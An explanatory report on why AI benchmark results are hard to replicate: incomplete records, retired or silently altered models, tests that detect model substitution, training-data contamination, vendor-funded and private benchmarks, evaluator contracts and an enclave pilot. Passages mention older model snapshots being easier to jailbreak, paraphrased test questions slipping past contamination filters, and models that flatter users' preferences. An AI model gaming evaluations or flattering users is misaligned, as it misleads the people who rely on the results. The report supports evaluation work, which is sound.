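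When the team re-ran three models on fourteen HELM benchmarks, the item-level files helped explain why some results differed from the official ones. On one benchmark, the two runs used different questions because a data-processing tool had changed the order of the rows. On another, the official answers from a model called Pythia were blank and scored zero, while the new run produced real answers that were mostly wrong. Someone comparing only the totals could easily have missed this, because a very low score looks much like zero. A few smaller disagreements remained unexplained, and the team notes that when details about the server are missing, a record can show that results differ without showing why.

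### The June 2026 audit of published results

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, used this database to examine 101,955 results from 30 organizations. Their four main percentages have different denominators:

| Finding | Number of cases | What counts as one case |
|---|---|---|
| 96.5% lack at least one basic setting | 50,461 | A model, a benchmark and a particular metric |
| Developers supply 0.0% of the basic settings on average, and third parties 16.6% | 180 | A model and a benchmark for which both a developer and a third party reported results |
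| 98.2% have only one reporter | 49,865 | A model and a benchmark, whatever the metric |
| 51.9% have scores that diverge by more than 5% | 181 | A model, a benchmark and a metric for which at least two organizations reported scores |

The basic settings are the temperature and the maximum answer length. For agent tests, they also include the evaluation plan and the limits on the agent, which were missing in every case. This standard is low, since it doesn't require the prompt, yet 96.5% of the cases failed it.

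But "missing" here means missing from the database. A vendor may have published the temperature it used in a system card, and the person who copied the score into the database may have left it out. Google's notes on Gemini 3.5 Flash, for example, describe the sampling settings. So the 0.0% for developers may reflect how people collect vendors' results as well as what vendors disclose. Readers would still have to search for each setting by hand.

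The 51.9% is 94 of 181 cases, a tiny part of the database, so it doesn't mean that half of all published scores are unreliable. About 900 model-benchmark pairs had more than one reporter, and only 7.2% of those, or about 65, contained a divergence. In most of the others, the parties presumably hadn't reported the same metric, so their scores couldn't be compared.

Some of the 94 divergences may not be real, because the 5% threshold is the same for tests of any length, and chance alone can produce a gap that size on a short test. The software that matches names also makes mistakes. When Reuel, Chim and colleagues checked samples of 200, it had identified 98.3% of models correctly but only 77.4% of benchmarks. In one of their examples, Hugging Face reported a score of 20.9% for "Llama 3.2" on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro, while Arcadia Impact reported 61.8%. Llama 3.2 is a family of models of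 very different sizes, so the two organizations may have tested different ones. A more convincing example is GPT-5 on the mathematics test MATH-500, for which three organizations published scores from 84.7% to 98.9%.

These problems have less effect on the finding that 98.2% of pairs have a single reporter. Even if the software had missed several hundred second reports, the share would still be well above 90%. Nearly all published results therefore have no second score to compare with the first.

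### What a complete record leaves open

Even if Model M's vendor publishes everything in the first table, the record is still the vendor's own account. If the vendor used a temperature of 0.2 but recorded 0.7, no format can detect the error. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi's validation program would accept a temperature of 999, because it checks only that the entry is a number.

Neither a successful re-run nor a perfect record can rule out discarded prompts or contamination, so replication materials don't replace registration or new questions. They make registration more useful, because a checker can compare the recorded settings with those in the registered plan. Reuel, Chim and colleagues worry that developers will present a high documentation score as if it showed that the evaluation itself was good.

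A checker can test whether the saved answers are genuine without repeating the whole evaluation. In the earlier example, 100 of Model M's 1,000 items are coin tosses, and it always gets 800 of the others right. The vendor's file shows 850 correct answers, and the checker picks 100 of those at random and asks the model the same questions again. If the answers are genuine, Model M should fail about three of the questions, because some of the coin tosses will come out differently. If the vendor had invented 85 of the 850, the sample would also include about ten invented answers, and the model would probably fail most of those questions. This check takes a tenth as many questions as a full re-run, but the vendor must still offer the same snapshot.

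## How vendor control of the model blocks replication

Suppose a university wants to re-run Model M's test in 2028 and has the questions, prompts, harness and every setting. It still needs Model M, which only the vendor can supply. By then the vendor may have withdrawn the model or altered it without renaming it.

### Retired models

An early case was Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model, which many researchers used. In March 2023 OpenAI told users that it would shut off access within days. The shutdown would have prevented anyone outside the company from repeating published experiments that relied on Codex. After researchers protested, OpenAI agreed to keep the model available to them through a special programme.

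Retirement is now routine. Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026), in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, searched the abstracts of biomedical papers for named models and compared the publication dates with the vendors' retirement dates. They found 8,931 mentions in 5,242 papers. In 42% of the mentions, the vendor had already retired the model when the paper came out or was due to retire it within two years. The table gives some of the dates, as they stood in July 2026:

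| Model | Retirement date | Papers | Papers published after retirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | January 4, 2024 | 63 | 32 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | September 24, 2025 | 101 | 43 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | October 28, 2025 | 172 | 57 |
| GPT-4 | October 23, 2026 | 2,466 | None yet |
| GPT-5 | December 11, 2026 | 170 | None yet |

The 42% includes results that could still be replicated before the model is retired. Only 2.9% of the mentions were of models that had already been retired. The share could also grow, because Wolfrath and colleagues didn't count GPT-4o as at risk. It accounted for about 15% of the mentions but had no retirement date in July. They also left out abstracts that said only "ChatGPT" or "Claude".

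Claude Sonnet 3.5 lasted about 16 months from release to retirement, and GPT-5 is due to last about as long. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026), an analysis of 1,845 publications that compared language models, found that the median model was 474 days old, or about 16 months, when the study appeared. A typical study of a model with that lifespan would come out just as the vendor retired the model. Preprints help, since in 2024 the median model was 226 days old in preprints and 504 days old in journal articles.

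Among cloud services that resell models, Amazon Bedrock guarantees at least 12 months between a model's launch and its retirement, and Azure OpenAI typically offers a year of full support followed by a period of extended access, according to tianpan.co's *The LLM contract clauses that actually matter* (2026). These periods start at launch, so a 12-month guarantee would have run out before the median study was published.

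Governments can also interrupt access. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models (*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, Lawfare, October 2026). Anthropic restored them on July 1. A team halfway through a re-run would have lost 19 days and then had to check whether the restored models were the same ones it had been testing.

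### Changes behind an unchanged name

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. In one test of whether a number was prime, GPT-4's success rate fell from 97.6% to 2.4% while GPT-3.5's improved, according to VentureBeat's *Not just in your head ChatGPT's behavior is changing say AI researchers*. Many readers concluded that GPT-4 had become less capable.

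Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) found that GPT-4's behaviour had changed, but found no evidence that it had lost an ability. They pointed out that every number in the test was prime, so a model could do well by always answering "prime". GPT-4 had switched from nearly always giving that answer to nearly always giving the opposite one. If the March version said "prime" 97.6% of the time whatever the number, and the June version said it 2.4% of the time, both would score 50% on a test in which half the numbers were prime.

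The criticism is right about ability, but the change would still have made a replication fail. A second team repeating the March test in June on the model then called "GPT-4" would have got 2.4% and might have accused the first team of a mistake.

Changes like this continue. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) monitored 189 endpoints, the addresses at which providers serve particular models. Every hour for more than four months, the researchers requested a single token from each endpoint and recorded the token probabilities. They identified 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints, about 15% of the total. When they asked about the changes, the providers Lambda and Nebius AI said they couldn't share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, so publishing a model's weights doesn't guarantee that the hosted version will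 stay the same. The method can detect very small shifts, so many of these changes may not have noticeably affected benchmark scores.

Users often suspect vendors of quietly weakening a model after launch to save money. *We measured Opus 5.5 for 30 days* (NinjaHawk, 2026) looked for this in Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. NinjaHawk first asked the model 2,336 questions four times each. It got about 97% of them either always right or always wrong, and small changes are hard to detect with such questions. NinjaHawk therefore kept 78 that the model sometimes missed and asked them every day. The model scored 58.4% in the first ten days, 59.2% in the next ten and 57.1% in the last ten. Neither change reached the threshold NinjaHawk had registered in advance.

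Each change had a standard error of 1.8 points, so the project could easily have missed a real fall of three points on these questions. But a fall of that size would lower the score on the original 2,336 questions by only about 0.1 points if the model did as well as before on the rest.

### Model equality testing

A benchmark score is a crude way to detect a change, because two different models can get the same score. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare the answers themselves. The checker chooses some prompts and collects several answers to each, both from a trusted copy of the model (the reference) and from the API. The null hypothesis, which the checker accepts unless the data contradict it, is that

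*P*(*y* | *x*) = *Q*(*y* | *x*)

for every prompt *x* and answer *y*, where *P* is the reference and *Q* the API. In other words, both give each possible answer with the same probability. Individual answers can differ, since a model's output normally varies at random.

The test works as follows:

1. The checker takes two answers to the same prompt and counts the positions at which they have the same character.
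2. After doing this for many pairs, the checker adds the average for pairs from the reference to the average for pairs from the API, and subtracts twice the average for mixed pairs. The result is an estimate of the distance between the two sources, which statisticians call the maximum mean discrepancy.
3. The checker shuffles the answers between the two sources many times and recalculates the distance. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a distance as large as the real one, the checker rejects the null hypothesis.

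Suppose two reference answers match at 12 positions on average, two API answers match at 20, and a reference answer and an API answer match at 10. The distance is then 12 + 20 − 2 × 10 = 12. If the API had served the same model, all three averages would have been similar and the distance close to zero.

Gao and colleagues tried the test on models they had altered in known ways. Some were quantized, which means storing the weights with fewer digits to make the model cheaper to run. Others carried a watermark, a slight bias in word choice that identifies the text as machine-written. With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4%. It also detected nearly every swap of one model for another, though its power fell to about 75% for some pairs of closely related Llama models. It was much weaker at detecting a mild reduction in precision, to 16 bits per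 number.

In the summer of 2024, researchers tested 31 endpoints through which nine companies served Meta's Llama models. Providers commonly use 16-bit precision, so the researchers flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both the full-precision and the 16-bit versions of the model. They flagged 11 of the 31. At their 1% false-alarm rate, they would expect fewer than one by chance. They flagged every Perplexity endpoint and none from Azure or Together.ai. The paper discloses that Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded Together, and that they didn't share the results with any provider before publication. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

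A replicator can take a failed test as a warning that the hosted model may behave differently from the one Meta published, but not as proof that it is worse. On the coding test HumanEval, differences in accuracy correlated only moderately with the measured distance (*R*² = 0.39).

Outsiders have difficulty getting reference answers for a closed model like Model M. They can save answers from the API in January and compare them with answers from June, which may reveal a change between those dates. But to check whether the public model matches the one the vendor tested before launch, they need several answers to each prompt that the vendor collected at that time. The specimen registration allows only one attempt per question, so the vendor would have to collect perhaps 250 extra answers, ten for each of 25 prompts, and a dishonest vendor could still generate them with the public model.

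### Cheaper tests and disputed alarms

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) later found the test less powerful. The test had less than a 20% chance of detecting quantization in smaller models, and its detection rate was often little higher than its 5% false-alarm rate. The two studies may have used different prompts and degrees of quantization, which could explain part of the disagreement. The 2025 paper also considers a provider that substitutes another model for only some requests, which makes the difference harder to detect. Passing the test is therefore weak evidence that the model is unchanged.

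These tests can also give false alarms. The same researchers found large distances between copies of one model, even at a reputable provider, and attributed them to differences in the software that runs the model. *CertClaim* (2026) makes the related objection that these tests compare a service with one reference configuration, so an honest provider's change of settings can look like a substitution. That is a good reason not to accuse a provider of fraud, but a replicator needs both the original settings and the original weights, and would want to know if either had changed.

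Some newer methods need fewer queries. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) uses prompts for which two possible next tokens are almost equally likely, so that even a tiny change in the model can change which one it picks. The paper reports that the method costs a thirtieth as much as the alternatives, and tries it on 131 endpoints. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses questions about obscure facts at the edge of a model's knowledge, where the model tends to repeat the same wrong answers. This method detected all 155 substitutions in a trial and raised no false alarms in 16 controls. In the field, it flagged 7 of 28 endpoints. Once the checker has a reference, an audit of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra costs about $0.67.

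Another method, the rank-based uniformity test, takes one answer per prompt from the API and typically 100 from a reference model running on the checker's own computer. *DiFR* (2025) explains that the test ranks the API's answer among the reference model's answers by probability. If the two models are the same, every rank is equally likely. The checker needs the reference model's internal probabilities, so for a closed model only the vendor could normally run this test.

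### Models that outsiders can't test

Vendors sometimes never release the model that earned the score, as with the chat version of Llama 4 Maverick. OpenAI announced in December 2024 that its o3 model had scored 87.5% on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-1. After OpenAI released o3 the following April, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported that the released version was a different model. The released version scored 53% at its medium setting.

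Cost can also block a replication. The run that scored 87.5% used about 172 times as much computing as a cheaper run, which the foundation initially priced at about $20 a task. At that rate, repeating the expensive run on 100 tasks would cost about $344,000. Model M's test would be much cheaper to repeat. Its 1,000 answers contain at most 8 million tokens, which would cost $200 at, say, $25 per million. Cost is a serious obstacle mainly for long agent tasks and for scores that depend on enormous amounts of computing.

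A vendor may also release a model only to organizations it chooses. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, giving it only to selected organizations so they could secure their software. For *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), Epoch AI had to work from public evidence. It found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but couldn't establish how much better the model was at finding them in practice.

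Outside evaluators chosen by the vendor can fill part of this gap. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with such evaluators, but also reports doubts about the field's independence. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, say that outside evaluators often get limited access, information and time. An evaluator that depends on the vendor for its next invitation also has a reason to avoid embarrassing the vendor.

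Even when a model is on general sale, the vendor can close a tester's account. In early 2024 the artist Reid Southen reported that the image company Midjourney had banned accounts Southen was using to show that its model could reproduce frames from films. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding third party AI research* notes that many companies also block certain requests and limit what their models can do, in ways that hinder safety research. A mathematics test is unlikely to trigger such a block, but a team checking a vendor's safety claim runs a greater risk because it has to send requests that look like abuse.

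### Expired findings and failed replications

When the original model is unavailable, researchers often test a newer one. Queen and Zou did this deliberately for 50 published findings, using 20 models that eight developers released between July 2024 and September 2026. (Zou also co-wrote the 2023 paper on ChatGPT.) Queen and Zou classed 44% of the findings as expired, 34% as weakened, 16% as persisting and 6% as stronger than before.

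Most of the expired findings were about failures that newer models no longer make, such as miscounting letters or missing a fact in the middle of a long text. The three that had strengthened were about AI judges that favour their own output, praise that follows the user's preferences, and "random" numbers that aren't uniform. Gubailovsky (2026), in the Russian magazine TechInsider, reports that models stopped overthinking simple arithmetic about six weeks after researchers described the problem, while a stereotype of Black women as resilient lasted more than three years.

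The 44% is not a rate of failed replication, because the models were different. What a new result can show depends on what the second team tested:

| Second test, on the same items | Possible reasons for a different result |
|---|---|
| Same snapshot and settings | Chance, or an error by either team |
| Same model name at a later date | Chance, an error, or a change to the model |
| Newer model | Chance, an error, or a difference between the models |

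A finding can stop holding because models have improved generally, or because vendors trained their models to avoid a well-known failure. Queen and Zou chose widely cited findings, which vendors are most likely to have noticed. Some of the original papers may also have been wrong, but only a test on the original models could show that. OpenAI had scheduled GPT-3.5 Turbo for retirement on October 23, 2026, ten days before Queen and Zou published their results.

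Queen and Zou also classified each finding by a trend fitted across all the models, so a finding can count as expired even if some current models still show the effect strongly. Customers therefore have to test a particular model to know whether it shows the effect.

*The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) uses the term "claim currency" for how well the evidence still supports a conclusion after models and the systems around them have changed. The claim "AI models score 85%" can become outdated with the next release, even though "Model M scored 85% in November 2026" stays true if the vendor's measurement was sound.

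### Keeping a model available for checking

Wolfrath and colleagues want journals to require papers to state the exact model version. This prevents confusion between versions, but does little to help anyone rerun an evaluation unless the vendor keeps that version available. Vendors refuse access because of the cost, the security of their technology and the risk of misuse. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) treats developers' privacy and security concerns as a real constraint on outside testing.

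The simplest remedy is for vendors to keep dated snapshots for a stated period. If the vendor already offers the model through an API, this adds little risk that somebody will steal the weights. It costs money, because computers reserved for an old model can't serve a popular one. To give other researchers a year after publication to repeat the median study, a vendor would have to keep the snapshot for 474 + 365 = 839 days from release, or about 2.3 years. Covering three-quarters of the studies published in 2026 would take about 3.9 years.

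For a vendor's own performance claims, a better rule would be to keep the snapshot for as long as the vendor advertises the score, plus a year. The vendor could then limit its costs by dropping old claims. Misuse remains a concern, because old snapshots keep their weaknesses. VentureBeat reported that GPT-4's June 2023 version was harder to jailbreak, or trick into ignoring its safeguards, than the March version. Keeping the March version on general sale would have let anyone continue to exploit those weaknesses.

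Giving only approved researchers access to retired models reduces that problem. Storage is cheap, since a trillion-parameter model's weights take up about 2 terabytes at 16 bits each. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. This makes access possible but doesn't grant it to anyone. A vendor could load each retired model for one week every six months and run all the approved tests then, which would cost far less than continuous service. The vendor would also have to preserve the old software. An outside panel should approve the researchers, because a vendor could otherwise turn away its critics.

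Legal protection is the least burdensome remedy for vendors. Stanford HAI proposes a "safe harbour", under which companies would promise not to sue good-faith researchers or close their accounts. Vendors worry that attackers would claim to be researchers, but they could make the protection conditional on rules, such as reporting dangerous flaws privately before publishing them. For an ordinary benchmark like Model M's mathematics test, the risk of misuse is so small that a vendor has little reason to refuse permission to run the test and publish the score. However, a safe harbour wouldn't give researchers access to models that the vendor has retired or never released.

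Wolfrath and colleagues recommend open weights for work that must stay reproducible for a long time, since no vendor can retire or alter a copy a checker has saved. However, the largest models need more hardware than most universities have. Gao and colleagues note that most users have to rely on hosting companies to run Llama 3.1 405B, which again raises the question of what model the host is serving.

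Vendors have stronger reasons to refuse to release a model's weights than to refuse the other remedies. Once the weights are public, rivals can study them, users can remove the safeguards, and the vendor can't take them back. A vendor could wait until it retires the model, when the weights have lost most of their commercial value. That might suit Model M, but not Mythos Preview, which would be just as good at hacking after it was retired.

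## How vendor control of data limits what outsiders can check

Even with a permanent copy of Model M's weights, a university couldn't look up whether the 1,000 test questions were in the training data, because the weights don't contain a readable list of documents. The vendor could search its own files, but vendors rarely let outsiders see them. Vendors also pay for some tests and report scores on others that nobody else can run.

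### Looking for traces of the training data

Knowing the training data can change how impressive a result looks. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of GPT-4 drawing a unicorn in TikZ, a language for describing diagrams in code. The drawing seems less remarkable once one knows that people have posted many TikZ animals online, which may have been in GPT-4's training data.

Outsiders who can't inspect the data have to look for traces in the model's behaviour. The main methods are these:

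| Method | What a positive result can show | Why a negative result proves little |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the model for the marker (canary) string in the test's files | The model has seen the string, though perhaps in a page that only discusses it | The vendor may have removed files with the marker and kept copies without it |
| Give the start of a question and see whether the model writes the rest | The model has seen the question, if the rest is long or odd enough that it couldn't guess it | A model can learn an answer without memorizing the wording |
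| Compare scores on questions from before and after the end of training | The model may have seen the older questions, or the newer ones may be harder | The newer questions may be easier, or the gap too small to measure |
| Test statistically whether the model finds the questions less surprising than similar unseen text | The model has probably seen some of them, if the two sets really are similar | The trace may be too faint to detect with so few questions |

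Comparing scores on older and newer questions requires a large test. Suppose half of Model M's questions date from before its training ended and half from after. The difference between two scores of about 85% on 500 questions each has a standard error of about 2.3 points. If exposure had added 4 points to the score on the older half, the checker would get a statistically significant result only about 40% of the time. New questions also lose their advantage if the model can find the answers by searching the web during the test, which *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) calls search-time contamination.

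The same paper notes that reworded questions often get past vendors' filters, which look for shared runs of words. Singh's *LeakScale* experiment showed that such copies can still raise a score. A vendor can therefore honestly report that it deleted every copy its filter found and still have a contaminated model.

### How large a leak has to be before a test finds it

Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, work out when "no evidence of contamination" means anything. Their checker gives each question a number, such as how probable the model finds its wording. The efficacy *e* of this measure is the gap between the averages for seen and unseen questions, divided by the standard deviation among the unseen ones. If the checker accepts a 5% false-alarm rate and wants an 80% chance of detecting a leak, the smallest share of leaked questions it can detect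 is about

2.486 / (*e* × √*m*),

where *m* is the number of questions tested. With 1,000 questions and an efficacy of 0.5, that is 16%. The checker usually has to estimate the average for unseen questions as well. If it uses 1,000 new ones for this, *m* falls to an effective 500 and the smallest detectable share rises to 22%. With an efficacy of 0.2, it is 56%.

Suppose 200 of the questions used to test Model M leaked, and the leak made the model 20 percentage points more likely to get each of them right. That would add 4 points to its score, but a leak-detection test with an efficacy of 0.2 would miss the leak more than three-quarters of the time.

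The formula is only a rough guide. When Shihab and colleagues used it to choose sample sizes, it failed in all nine cases that passed their checks for a fair comparison, so they recommend simulating the actual test instead. They also note that testing more questions won't help if exposure leaves no trace the checker can observe. When they deliberately trained a small model on test questions, exact copies left a stronger trace than paraphrases. So paraphrases, which are the copies most likely to get past a vendor's filter, are also harder for outsiders to detect.

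In *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026) tested three statistical methods on data whose history they knew. With inconclusive results counted as wrong, the methods were right in 201 of 335 cases (60%), compared with about half for a coin toss.

LLM Dataset Inference compares the suspect text with similar text that the model hasn't seen. It wrongly flagged the training sections of MMLU and DROP in all three sizes of the open model OLMo 2, perhaps because the sections of a benchmark differ in style or difficulty. It also missed the training section of a medical exam benchmark in all seven medical models tested. A second method, Post-Hoc Dataset Inference, uses another model to write the comparison text. It got only 12 of 32 cases right with 2,000 documents to learn from, about as many as a typical benchmark has, and 23 with far more text.

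The third method, CoDeC, checks whether showing the model another example from the same dataset makes it less confident, which suggests that the model was trained on that dataset. CoDeC broadly separated training sources from unused benchmarks, but it gave similar scores to the training and test sections of the same dataset. The distinction matters because a vendor may legitimately train on a benchmark's training section but not its test section.

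All three methods need token probabilities, which vendors have a reason to withhold, since rivals could use them to infer how a model is built. Zarzecki and colleagues conclude that statistical tests can't yet replace openness about where training data came from.

### Why vendors keep the data secret

Bucknall and colleagues list several reasons a vendor might withhold its training data. The data can be expensive to collect, especially when people have to rate a model's answers, and competitors would benefit from seeing it. Some of it may be private material from users of the vendor's other services, which privacy laws such as the EU's GDPR may prevent the vendor from sharing. Secrecy can also help a vendor defend itself against copyright claims.

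The first two are good reasons not to publish the whole collection. But Model M's vendor could search its training data for each of the 1,000 questions and publish a list of matches, so others could recalculate the score without those questions. Outsiders would have to trust the search, and it could miss reworded copies. Copyright may make a vendor reluctant to publish even this list, since a matching question from a particular website could suggest that the vendor had copied the site. Copyright owners have a legitimate interest in finding that out, so this is a weaker reason for secrecy than users' privacy.

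### FrontierMath

A private test avoids much of this guesswork if no vendor has seen it. In November 2024, the research organization Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of several hundred unpublished mathematics problems, without disclosing that OpenAI had funded it. Epoch AI disclosed the funding around December 20, when OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems, up from a previous best of 2%. Epoch AI did not explain until January 2025 who owned the problems and who could see them.

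According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, owned them all and could see the solutions to all but 50. Epoch AI needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement publicly, which it requested before the November announcement and received before the o3 announcement. The agreement allowed Epoch AI to tell the mathematicians who wrote the problems that an AI company was paying, but many of them didn't know. Epoch AI accepted that it should have been more open and promised to tell future contributors about funding and data access before they took part.

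Epoch AI also said it had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the problems. OpenAI's side said it had not used them to guide o3's development at all. The second assurance is broader, because a vendor can also benefit from a test by using it to pick the model variant or prompt that scores best. Outsiders couldn't check either assurance. Testing o3 on the 50 held-out problems would have helped, but Epoch AI hadn't finished preparing them. Its lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed OpenAI's score but said Epoch AI couldn't vouch for it before testing the model on the held-out set, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

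Held-out problems have since provided some evidence about later models. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that, on the three easier tiers, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the 237 problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the other 53. On Tier 4, the hardest, the model solved 25% of the 28 problems that OpenAI could see and 55% of the 20 that it couldn't. Neither difference was statistically significant.

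The first comparison is weak evidence that access didn't help. The difference has a standard error of about 7.5 points, so a comparison this small would usually miss even a real gain of 10 points. An earlier experiment in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* also gave no sign that access helped. GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems in two runs, and five of them were among the 20 held out. This comparison is smaller still, but the difference goes the other way, and OpenAI had neither the questions nor the solutions for the held-out problems.

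Secrecy also made it harder for outsiders to find mistakes. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. On June 12, it released a revised version with 135 problems corrected and 12 removed, together 42% of the original set. Vendors had been quoting scores on the flawed version for a year and a half.

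Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that the revised dataset has 338 problems, 12 of them public, and that OpenAI still has exclusive access to a subset. If GPT-6 Astra's reported 98% on Tier 4 refers to this version, the model failed about one of the tier's 43 problems. It would therefore have solved nearly all of any problems held out from OpenAI, so OpenAI's access could not explain the score.

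Vendor funding is useful because writing hundreds of hard problems is expensive, and Epoch AI had approached several potential funders. Exclusive access is harder to justify, because OpenAI's rivals couldn't study the same problems. Epoch AI offers fairer terms for a newer collection of unsolved problems, according to its *FrontierMath* page. Anyone can pay for access to the programs that check solutions, and Epoch AI promises not to give any organization exclusive access. Because nobody has solved these problems, models also can't have memorized the solutions.

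### Amazon's private coding test

With FrontierMath, an outside organization could at least run the test. When Amazon (2026) introduced Ergo, an open-weight model, on December 1, it also reported scores on FMR-Bench, an in-house test with tasks from Amazon's own businesses. These are some of the results for Ergo and its strongest open-weight rival, Kimi K3.1 Pro:

| Test | Type | Ergo | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
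|---|---|---|---|
| AI SWE (part of FMR-Bench) | Internal | 65.4 | 58.6 |
| Ultra Long Horizon (part of FMR-Bench) | Internal | 20.5 | 13.1 |
| DeepSWE | Public | 74.2 | 77.9 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Public | 46.2 | 63.3 |
| AutomationBench-AA | Public | 70.0 | 73.3 |

Ergo beat every other open-weight model on all three parts of FMR-Bench, but on only one of the nine public benchmarks in Amazon's comparison. Amazon considers the internal FMR-Bench tasks the most objective measure because it keeps their data out of training. That argument has some merit, since K3.1 Pro has shown signs of having memorized unstated rules from Terminal-Bench 4.0.

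Tasks from Amazon's businesses may suit a model that Amazon trained for similar work, even if the model never saw those tasks. Keeping the tasks out of training also wouldn't stop Amazon from choosing the version of Ergo that did best on them. An outsider can't tell how much of Ergo's lead comes from this similarity, from the choice of version, or from contamination of the public tests. In Amazon's favour, it published internal results in which Ergo lost badly. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 scored 85.3 on AI SWE.

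The significance of Ergo's 6.8-point lead over Kimi also depends on the number of tasks in AI SWE. Assuming the two scores are independent, the lead would be about one standard error with 100 tasks and about three with 1,000.

Outsiders can still check a good deal. Amazon marks which scores come from independently run leaderboards and which from its own runs, and both models' AutomationBench-AA scores are independent. Ergo's weights are available for download, so anyone with enough hardware can re-run the public tests or try the model on new tasks. A company that wants to use Ergo for its software could write 100 tasks from its own projects and compare the two models on them. It would learn more about how they would perform on its work than it would from FMR-Bench.

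Other rankings can test Amazon's broader claims. EconoTimes' *Amazon’s Ergo Tops U.S. Open-Weight Agent Rankings at 1,108* (2026) reports that one index of agent performance put Ergo first among US open-weight models and fourth among open models overall. That ranking agrees with the public benchmarks better than with Ergo's first place on FMR-Bench, but the index measures different tasks, so it can't show that the FMR-Bench scores are wrong. An outside evaluator could check those scores only if Amazon let them see the tasks and run them.

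### What an evaluator's contract should allow

Outside evaluators often need a vendor's permission to use an unreleased model or a private test, and the contract can determine what the public learns. The table compares the terms Epoch AI has disclosed for FrontierMath with terms that would better protect an evaluator of Model M:

| Question | FrontierMath | Better terms for Model M |
|---|---|---|
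| Who may publish results? | Epoch AI may publish evaluations of any model | The evaluator, by a fixed date, whatever the score |
| May the vendor delay or edit the report? | Epoch AI's account doesn't say | The vendor gets ten days to point out errors, trade secrets and security risks, but the evaluator decides on the text |
| May the evaluator name the funder? | Only with OpenAI's permission | Yes, at any time |
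| May others see the questions? | Only with OpenAI's written permission | Independent reviewers may, under a confidentiality agreement |
| What does the vendor see before the test? | All the commissioned problems and most of the solutions | The general subject and format, but no questions or answers |

The evaluators' right to publish matters most. Suppose a vendor claims 85% accuracy for Model M, its true accuracy is 83%, and 20 evaluators each test it on their own 500 questions. By luck, two or three of them will get 85% or more. If the vendor can block the other reports, readers will see two or three independent confirmations and no failures. Delaying reports for a long time can have nearly the same effect as blocking them. If the vendor withdraws a model 16 months after launch, a report published a year after launch is useful to customers for only four months.

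Vendors have good reasons to see a draft. A report might reveal how the safeguards work, which would help people get around them, or describe a security flaw the vendor hasn't fixed. The evaluator can remove such details and say that it has done so, but it shouldn't have to remove a low score.

Evaluators have secrets to protect as well, because a vendor that knows the questions or the scoring method can build its model to do well on them. The vendor of a closed model could also record the questions it receives during testing, which is the risk that worried GSM1k's makers. Bucknall and colleagues say this is why o3 was tested on the "semi-private" questions of the ARC-AGI puzzle test rather than its fully held-out set. A contract can forbid the vendor to keep the questions, but the evaluator would struggle to check whether the vendor had complied.

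## Testing a closed model on secret questions

An evaluator could keep its questions secret from the vendor by running Model M on its own computers, but the vendor would then have to hand over the weights, which a rival could copy and use. Vendors rarely agree to this. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) say in *Double Blind Evals* that they know of no outside evaluator that has received a frontier model's weights to keep its test secret.

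The developer and the evaluator can keep the model's weights and the test questions secret from each other by running the test on a computer that neither can look inside, or by letting a third party see both. A mathematical proof can also protect the weights, but not the questions.

### The August 2026 pilot

On August 27, 2026, five organizations announced that they had tested a closed model on secret questions while keeping the model's weights secret. Google DeepMind supplied the model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, tested it on prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the consortium MLCommons. Miles Brundage, first author of the 2020 report on verifiable claims, leads AVERI. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own prompts, designed to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore.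 OpenMined, another non-profit, provided the software, PySyft.

The AILuminate prompts came from a reserve set that no model had processed. They covered chemical, biological, nuclear and similar weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime.

The model ran in a secure enclave, an area of a computer that is isolated by hardware so that the machine's operator cannot read its contents. The chip encrypts the enclave's memory with a key it creates when the enclave starts and destroys when the enclave stops. The machine, in Google's cloud, had an Intel processor and one NVIDIA H100 graphics processor.

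Trask and colleagues describe the procedure in seven steps:

1. The vendor gathers its weights and the code that runs the model. The evaluator gathers its prompts and evaluation code.
2. One of them starts the enclave and pays for it. This side can switch the enclave off, but has no other special powers.
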